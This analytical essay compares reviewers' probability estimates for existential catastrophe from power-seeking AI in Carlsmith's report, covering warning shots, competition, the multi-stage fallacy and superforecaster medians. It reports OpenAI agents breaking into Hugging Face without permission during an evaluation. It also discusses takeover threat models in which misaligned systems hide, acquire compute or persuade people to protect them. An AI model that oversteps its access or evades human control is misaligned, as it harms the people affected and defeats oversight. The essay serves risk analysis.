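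The argument is weaker if the damage comes from many systems. Thousands of thefts and acts of sabotage could together cause a trillion dollars in damage without any one system coming close to taking over. People would then have time to respond, although they might get used to the losses.

Anonymous 1, a software engineer on an AI research team, gave high-impact failures only a 10% chance, expecting warning shots and feedback loops to prevent them. The reviewer thought Carlsmith's comparison with climate change was misleading, since far more actors can emit greenhouse gases than will be able to build APS systems. Carlsmith expected the number of capable developers to grow, so the advantage of having few might not last.

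Yet Anonymous 1 put disempowerment at 90% if high-impact failures did occur, close to Kokotajlo's 95%. Anonymous 1's estimates are consistent, because if small failures normally lead to correction, a trillion-dollar failure means that the usual safeguards have failed. A reviewer can therefore accept Kokotajlo's 95% without being a pessimist. Multiplying the probabilities of the two premises gives 9% for Anonymous 1 and 85.5% for Kokotajlo, and nearly all of that difference comes from what they expected to happen before the first high-impact failure.

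### What the pandemic suggests about the response

Soares described COVID-19 as a ten-trillion-dollar warning shot about pandemics, and he bet that society would waste it. He doubted that governments would even ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter pathogens in ways that can make them more dangerous. He argued that only a handful of academics defended that research, whereas enormous business interests support AI. Carlsmith found this example fairly compelling.

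Aschenbrenner drew nearly the opposite lesson in his answers to *Alignment report reviewer questions*. Authorities had suspended the Johnson & Johnson vaccine over extremely rare side effects. In 2020, no country had run human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers, although he thought these could have brought vaccines forward by six months or more. He concluded that society is too cautious about new technology and would take extraordinary steps to shut down dangerous AI.

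Both men may be right about the pandemic. Regulators often act quickly against a particular product when they already have authority over it and can trace the harm. They find it harder to stop a whole line of research because of harm it might cause later. If investigators traced an AI failure to one company, regulators would probably act against that company's system, but this would not help much if other companies kept building similar ones.

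Carlsmith thought a sufficiently terrible failure would change the course of research. He imagined an AI that crashed the financial system and killed 50 million people before humans regained control by turning off the internet. He could easily picture research bans and threats of war against countries that built large computing clusters. Soares agreed that this might be enough, but he thought such a failure was unlikely because only a narrow range of outcomes would qualify.

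Smaller warnings could still help governments, which tend to act only after something has gone wrong. The essay *preparing for a warning shot* argues that such events let people call for a response to failures that have already happened, rather than ones that might. It adds that people may draw the wrong lessons from these events.

### Whether competition would keep misaligned AI in check

Aschenbrenner accepted Carlsmith's 65% probability of high-impact failures but halved his probability of disempowerment to 20%. He pointed out that the world already contains powerful agents whose aims conflict with everyone else's, but other countries and institutions keep them in check. His examples were Amazon and China, which has a huge military and the brainpower of 1.4 billion people. He expected misaligned AI systems to face similar opposition, including from specialised AI for cyber defence.

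Carlsmith replied that humans could lose all power even if AI systems compete with each other. Humans compete with each other constantly and no single human rules the world, but humans still decide what happens to chimpanzees. Similarly, several AI systems could each try to maximise clicks on a different website and limit each other's power, while no human institution could compete with any of them.

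Humans could stay competitive if they had aligned systems as capable as the misaligned ones. Otherwise they would need some other advantage, such as control of computing power or better cybersecurity. Carlsmith thought such advantages would be a temporary fix at best if AI kept improving. Aschenbrenner suggested that the US Navy could intercept chip shipments and that missiles could destroy data centres. Carlsmith answered that running an AI takes much less computing power than training it, and that a misaligned system might hide, buy what it needed or persuade people to protect it.

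They also disagreed about turning one AI against another. Aschenbrenner thought this would be fairly easy, since American and Chinese military systems would have strong incentives to fight each other, and he found it implausible that many different systems would go wrong in the same way. Carlsmith thought they obviously could, because if nobody knows how to align APS systems, everyone who builds one will build a misaligned one. Someone who wants a misaligned system to win a fight also has a reason to give it more resources and autonomy.

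Carlsmith makes the stronger argument, because Aschenbrenner's examples all involve rivals that depend on human workers, soldiers or customers. But Carlsmith agreed that bargaining between humans and competing AI systems would be reassuring if progress was slow. Competition could give people more time, but how much that helps depends on whether they use it to solve the alignment problem.

### The July 2026 break-in

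In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident fits one of the alarming signs Carlsmith listed in 2021, because the agents accessed systems without permission.

The break-in shows that at least some misaligned behaviour becomes visible before AI systems can take over. This is consistent with Kokotajlo's view, because he expected weaker warnings rather than none, and he made an exception for systems with short-term goals. The break-in is therefore little evidence about whether a system with long-term plans would keep quiet.

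The damage was far below Carlsmith's trillion-dollar threshold for a high-impact failure, and the agents were in an evaluation rather than working for customers. The incident therefore provides almost no evidence about Kokotajlo's 95% estimate, which concerns what happens after a failure of that size.

Kokotajlo's doubts about the response are easier to test, but July's break-in is too recent to settle them. Authorities could punish one company without anyone learning how to prevent the next incident. Better containment would help, but it would not show that developers had changed their agents' goals. Whether the break-in counts as a warning shot under his 2020 definition depends on how much it changes the views of governments and AI researchers.

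## From the separate probabilities to 65%, and how other reviewers compared

In his comment under the reviews Carlsmith published, Kokotajlo attributed the gap between his 43.5% product and his 65% total to the multi-stage fallacy. This is the mistake of underestimating how likely an event is by splitting it into many steps and giving each step too low a probability.

Kokotajlo gave 77% for timelines, so his answers for the other five premises would have to average about 97% for the product to reach 65%, and they average 89%. Changing one answer would not have been enough, since even 100% for alignment difficulty, his lowest answer, would have raised the product only to 58%. Nine reviewers have a number for every premise in Carlsmith's table, and Kokotajlo is the only one whose total differs noticeably from the product.

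### How splitting a claim can lower its probability

As soon as the draft appeared, a commenter on Carlsmith's announcement guessed that the fallacy was the main methodological reason their total differed from his. Soares later explained in more detail that people who want to look reasonably uncertain tend to give each step around 50%, so six steps multiply to about 1.6% and three to 12.5%, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's 5% lies between those figures, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected the format. Falling in that range is weak evidence on its own, since Carlsmith's answers ranged from 40% to 95% and averaged about 61%.

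The multiplication is valid, so any mistake must be in the numbers or in the choice of steps. One possible mistake is to estimate the later premises without assuming that the earlier ones are true. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or double-headed. Someone who gives every toss a 75% chance of heads will put the chance of six heads in a row at 18%. The right answer is 51%, because each head makes it more likely that the coin is double-headed. If all the earlier tosses were heads, the chances of heads on the six tosses should be 75%, 83%, 90%, 94%, 97% and 98%.

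Soares thought that if the first few premises about AI came true, whoever listed them in advance probably had some insight into AI, and the later probabilities should be much closer to 100%. Carlsmith agreed in principle and suggested some factors that might link the premises, such as very rapid progress, general incompetence, or Eliezer Yudkowsky being right about AI. Yudkowsky is a prominent pessimist and Soares's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). But Carlsmith saw little connection between how hard alignment is and when advanced AI arrives.

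Kokotajlo's answers already rise roughly this way, from 75% for alignment difficulty to 90%, 95% and 98% for the last three premises. If he chose those numbers with the earlier premises in mind, it isn't clear what he still had to correct.

He may just have been reluctant to write down numbers like 97%. Soares tested this on himself. He had reached 77% with three premises and expected to get less with Carlsmith's six. He got 69%, even though he knew about the problem and gave two of the six premises 100%. Garfinkel's answers multiplied to 0.4%, and he said he would have predicted closer to a couple of percent. He thought the long chain of premises might have biased him downwards, and Carlsmith was sympathetic to that possibility. But it's also possible that the prediction was too high.

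Treating a step as required is also a mistake if catastrophe could happen without it. Someone might deploy a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity without any strong incentive. A reader of the reviews pointed out that programmers run software hundreds of times on their own machines before they deploy it, so a system could do harm during a test. Carlsmith doubted that such cases made up close to half of the risk, because nearly every story of an AI takeover involves enormous damage and the disempowerment of humanity. Cases that skip a step would have to make up a third of Kokotajlo's 65% to explain his whole adjustment.

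Soares showed that a chain of steps can also make survival look unlikely. In his example, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research culture. Giving these probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% produces a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith replied that people might survive without all three, which is a good objection, and critics raise the same kind of objection to his own six premises. He thought the right number of steps depended on the claim, since some probabilities really are the product of several small ones, such as the chance that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you.

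The fallacy is a good reason to distrust totals from long chains of probabilities, especially very low totals. But it can't be used to calculate how much to add, and Kokotajlo added more than 20 points, while using six steps lowered Soares's estimate by only 8.

### Kokotajlo's shorter calculation

Kokotajlo had already tried a two-step calculation in the discussion under Carlsmith's April announcement. He put the chance of APS systems by 2035 at 60%, thought anything below 30% was unreasonable, and guessed that Carlsmith would accept at least 10%. He put the chance of existential catastrophe at about 50% if they arrived that soon. Even 10% would then give a 5% risk by 2035, so he argued that the risk by 2070 must be well above 5%. His own 60% gives a 30% risk by 2035.

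This calculation jointly considers risk factors that may well occur together. Kokotajlo argued that if APS systems arrived early, there would be less alignment research, faster progress from the first dangerous systems to much more capable ones, and few or no warning shots. But the result depends on the 50%, which Carlsmith rejected. He did not think early arrival implied such fast progress, and he expected warning shots whether APS systems arrived before or after 2035.

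Kokotajlo also objected to the 10% that results from multiplying the probabilities of Carlsmith's third, fourth and fifth premises. He read it as 90% confidence that people would solve the alignment problem in time. He thought similar reasoning about warnings and cautious leaders would have put the risk of nuclear winter below 10%, when the real risk had been higher.

Carlsmith answered that his optimism came partly from the chance that alignment would not be very hard, a reason specific to AI. He also doubted that a nuclear winter would permanently disempower or kill everyone. This second point weakens the comparison considerably, because nuclear winter is more like a high-impact failure than like permanent disempowerment, and Carlsmith's third and fourth premises together imply a 26% chance of such a failure.

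### Deferring to pessimists

Carlsmith's table lists another of Kokotajlo's objections as an "argument from minimal deference to pessimists" but does not explain it. The argument is plausibly that someone who reaches 5% by their own reasoning should raise their estimate if they know that some well-informed people say 80%. Giving those people only a 10% chance of being right would raise it to 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 80%, or 12.5%.

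Carlsmith made a similar suggestion to Soares, which was to estimate the chance of advanced AI by 2070 and then ask how likely it is that Yudkowsky and others at MIRI are right about what would follow. Another reviewer commented under Soares's review that many knowledgeable people thought 5% was far too low, and that their view should be at least partly represented.

One reply is that optimists deserve some weight too. How much they change the result depends on how one averages the opinions. The table compares an ordinary average of the probabilities with an average of their log odds, where odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't.

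| Weights | Average of probabilities | Average of log odds |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on an estimate of 5%, 10% on 80% | 12.5% | 7.5% |
| 80% on 5%, 10% on 80%, 10% on 0.1% | 12.0% | 5.2% |

With the ordinary average, the optimists barely change the result, because they can lower an estimate of 5% by at most 5 points, while pessimists can raise it by up to 95. With log odds, the optimists cancel nearly all of the pessimists' effect. The ordinary average is correct if the weights are the chances that each group is right. Averaging log odds makes more sense for combining people who have different evidence, although one extremely confident person can then change the result a lot.

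So the argument works fairly well against a 5% estimate that ignores other people's views. It works less well if the 5% already includes some chance that the pessimists are right, because the calculation would then count their view twice. It also does little to explain Kokotajlo's own total. To get from 43.5% to 65% by deferring to people who say 80%, he would have had to give them much more than minimal weight, about 59%.

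### The twelve public reviews

Open Philanthropy did not choose the reviewers as a representative sample. According to an explanation under the reviews Carlsmith published, it approached some because it expected them to have well-developed disagreements with the report, in either direction. Others were thoughtful people from different backgrounds, and some came through the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre in Oxford. When a reader asked why there were so few mainstream machine learning researchers, the answer was that learning their reactions had not been a priority. An economist also wrote a review but declined to make it public in this format.

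| Reviewer | Overall estimate by 2070 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 0.00002% | Doubts that AI will seek power or permanently disempower people |
| Anonymous 2 | Below 0.001% | Considers permanent disempowerment very unlikely |
| Ben Garfinkel | 0.4% | Training may easily favour systems that do not seek power |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 0.5% | Longer timelines, and competition makes correction easier |
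| David Wallace | 2% | Much longer timelines |
| Anonymous 1 | 2% | Small failures will prevent large ones |
| Christian Tarsney | 3.5% | More optimistic about avoiding high-impact failures |
| Neel Nanda | 9% | Expects alignment to be hard, but less sure about incentives |
| Ben Levinstein | 12% | Expects alignment to be hard, but humans have other advantages |
| Eli Lifland | 30% | Too many developers would have to avoid a mistake |
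| Daniel Kokotajlo | 65% | Short timelines and an inadequate response |
| Nate Soares | At least 77% | Too little time to solve alignment, and an incompetent response |

The median is about 2.75% and the mean about 17%. Kokotajlo's and Soares's estimates account for about 70% of the mean. Averaging the log odds gives 1.3%, or 3.4% without Thorstad's estimate. Two reviews were added to the page later, Lifland's in October 2022 and Levinstein's in July 2023, but they made little difference. Without them, the median is 2% and the mean 16%.

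Thorstad's total is so low mainly because he gave alignment difficulty 0.1% and disempowerment 0.5%. He later developed his doubts about the argument in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He argues that even if power would help an AI achieve most of its goals, it may have other goals that stop it from seizing power. Thorstad would find more money useful, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. For the argument to succeed, AI systems would have to want power so much that they would accept permanently disempowering humanity to get it.

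He thinks the usual examples of misaligned goals fall far short of this. In one, an agent trained to open chests with keys started collecting keys and ignoring the chests. He also asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research, it refused and gave moral reasons.

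A model's answer in a conversation is limited evidence of what a more capable agent would do. Thorstad's conclusion is more modest than his 2021 estimate, because he argues only that the leading arguments do not show that AI systems would seek power in ways that would cause a catastrophe. Someone could agree and still put the probability of alignment difficulty at 15%, as Garfinkel did.

The multi-stage objection applies especially strongly to Thorstad's 0.5% for disempowerment. He gave that probability on the condition that an event he considered a thousand-to-one chance had already happened, and that misaligned systems had then done a trillion dollars of damage. Anyone so badly surprised should have less confidence in the views that led them to expect safety.

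### Lifland and Soares

Lifland, who later worked with Kokotajlo on timelines forecasts, is the most useful comparison because he gave the same answers as Kokotajlo for incentives, alignment difficulty and high-impact failures. He gave lower probabilities for timelines (65%), disempowerment (80%) and catastrophe (95%). His answers multiply to 30%, and he kept that as his total. Kokotajlo's 65% is about 2.2 times as high. About half of that ratio comes from his higher answers on those three premises, which multiply the total by 1.45, and the rest comes from his adjustment, which multiplies it by 1.49.

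Lifland kept the product of his probabilities even though he also thought the format made estimates too low. He compared the problem to a strategy board game, in which players look for a position from which they are likely to win. For AI, that position would be a stable situation in which nobody deploys a system that disempowers humanity. He argued that reviewers who imagine one AI system or group of systems may forget how many developers have to avoid the same mistake. Carlsmith agreed that such stability mattered but thought a broader focus on good outcomes would bring in too many other issues, such as misuse of AI. Lifland put the risk of any existential catastrophe involving AI at about 35–40%, including 5 to 10 percentage points for scenarios outside the six premises.

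Soares avoided much of the problem by using three premises. He gave timelines 85%, alignment difficulty 95%, and existential catastrophe from misaligned systems 95%, which multiply to 77%. He thought even this was too low. Most of his hope came from the chance that advanced AI would take longer than he expected, and he would have given humanity much better odds if it arrived after 2070.

Apart from timelines, Kokotajlo's final view was close to Soares's. If APS systems become feasible by 2070, Soares's numbers imply a 90% chance of catastrophe and Kokotajlo's stated total implies 84%. Kokotajlo's six separate answers imply only 57%.

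### The superforecasters

In 2023 Good Judgment, a forecasting company, collected reviews from 21 superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. Open Philanthropy paid for the work, and Carlsmith added the results to his page in October. The group's medians were:

- timelines: 80%
- incentives: 90%
- alignment difficulty: 58%
- high-impact failures: 25%
- disempowerment: 5%
- catastrophe: 40%

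The superforecasters put the overall probability at 1%, mainly because of their last three answers, which multiply to only 0.5%, compared with 84% for Kokotajlo and 25% for Carlsmith. Their first three answers, which include whether advanced AI will arrive and be hard to align, multiply to 42%, closer to Kokotajlo's 52% than to Carlsmith's 21%. Todd found that superforecasters have since underestimated AI progress, but that doesn't explain this disagreement, because they gave APS systems by 2070 a slightly higher probability than Kokotajlo did.

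All six medians multiply to 0.2%, a fifth of the group's stated total. The product of medians generally doesn't match the group's total, since the middle answer to each question can come from a different person, so the gap may not reflect the multi-stage fallacy. Forecasters also answered a new survey question about the fallacy, on whether and in which direction their product differed from the total they would have given directly.

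### Later revisions

In the May 2022 note in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith raised his total to above 10%. Shorter timelines alone cannot explain the change, because they could have raised the total to 7.9% at most. Raising his probability for disempowerment from 40% to about 78% would have been enough, and he had told Soares he might revise that premise. The new total was about twice the product of his published answers, while Kokotajlo's total was 1.5 times his own product, so Carlsmith by then had the larger gap to explain.

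Carlsmith's table still lists Kokotajlo's estimate as 65%. If Kokotajlo became certain that APS systems would be feasible by 2070 and changed none of his other probabilities, his estimate would rise to the 84% calculated above.
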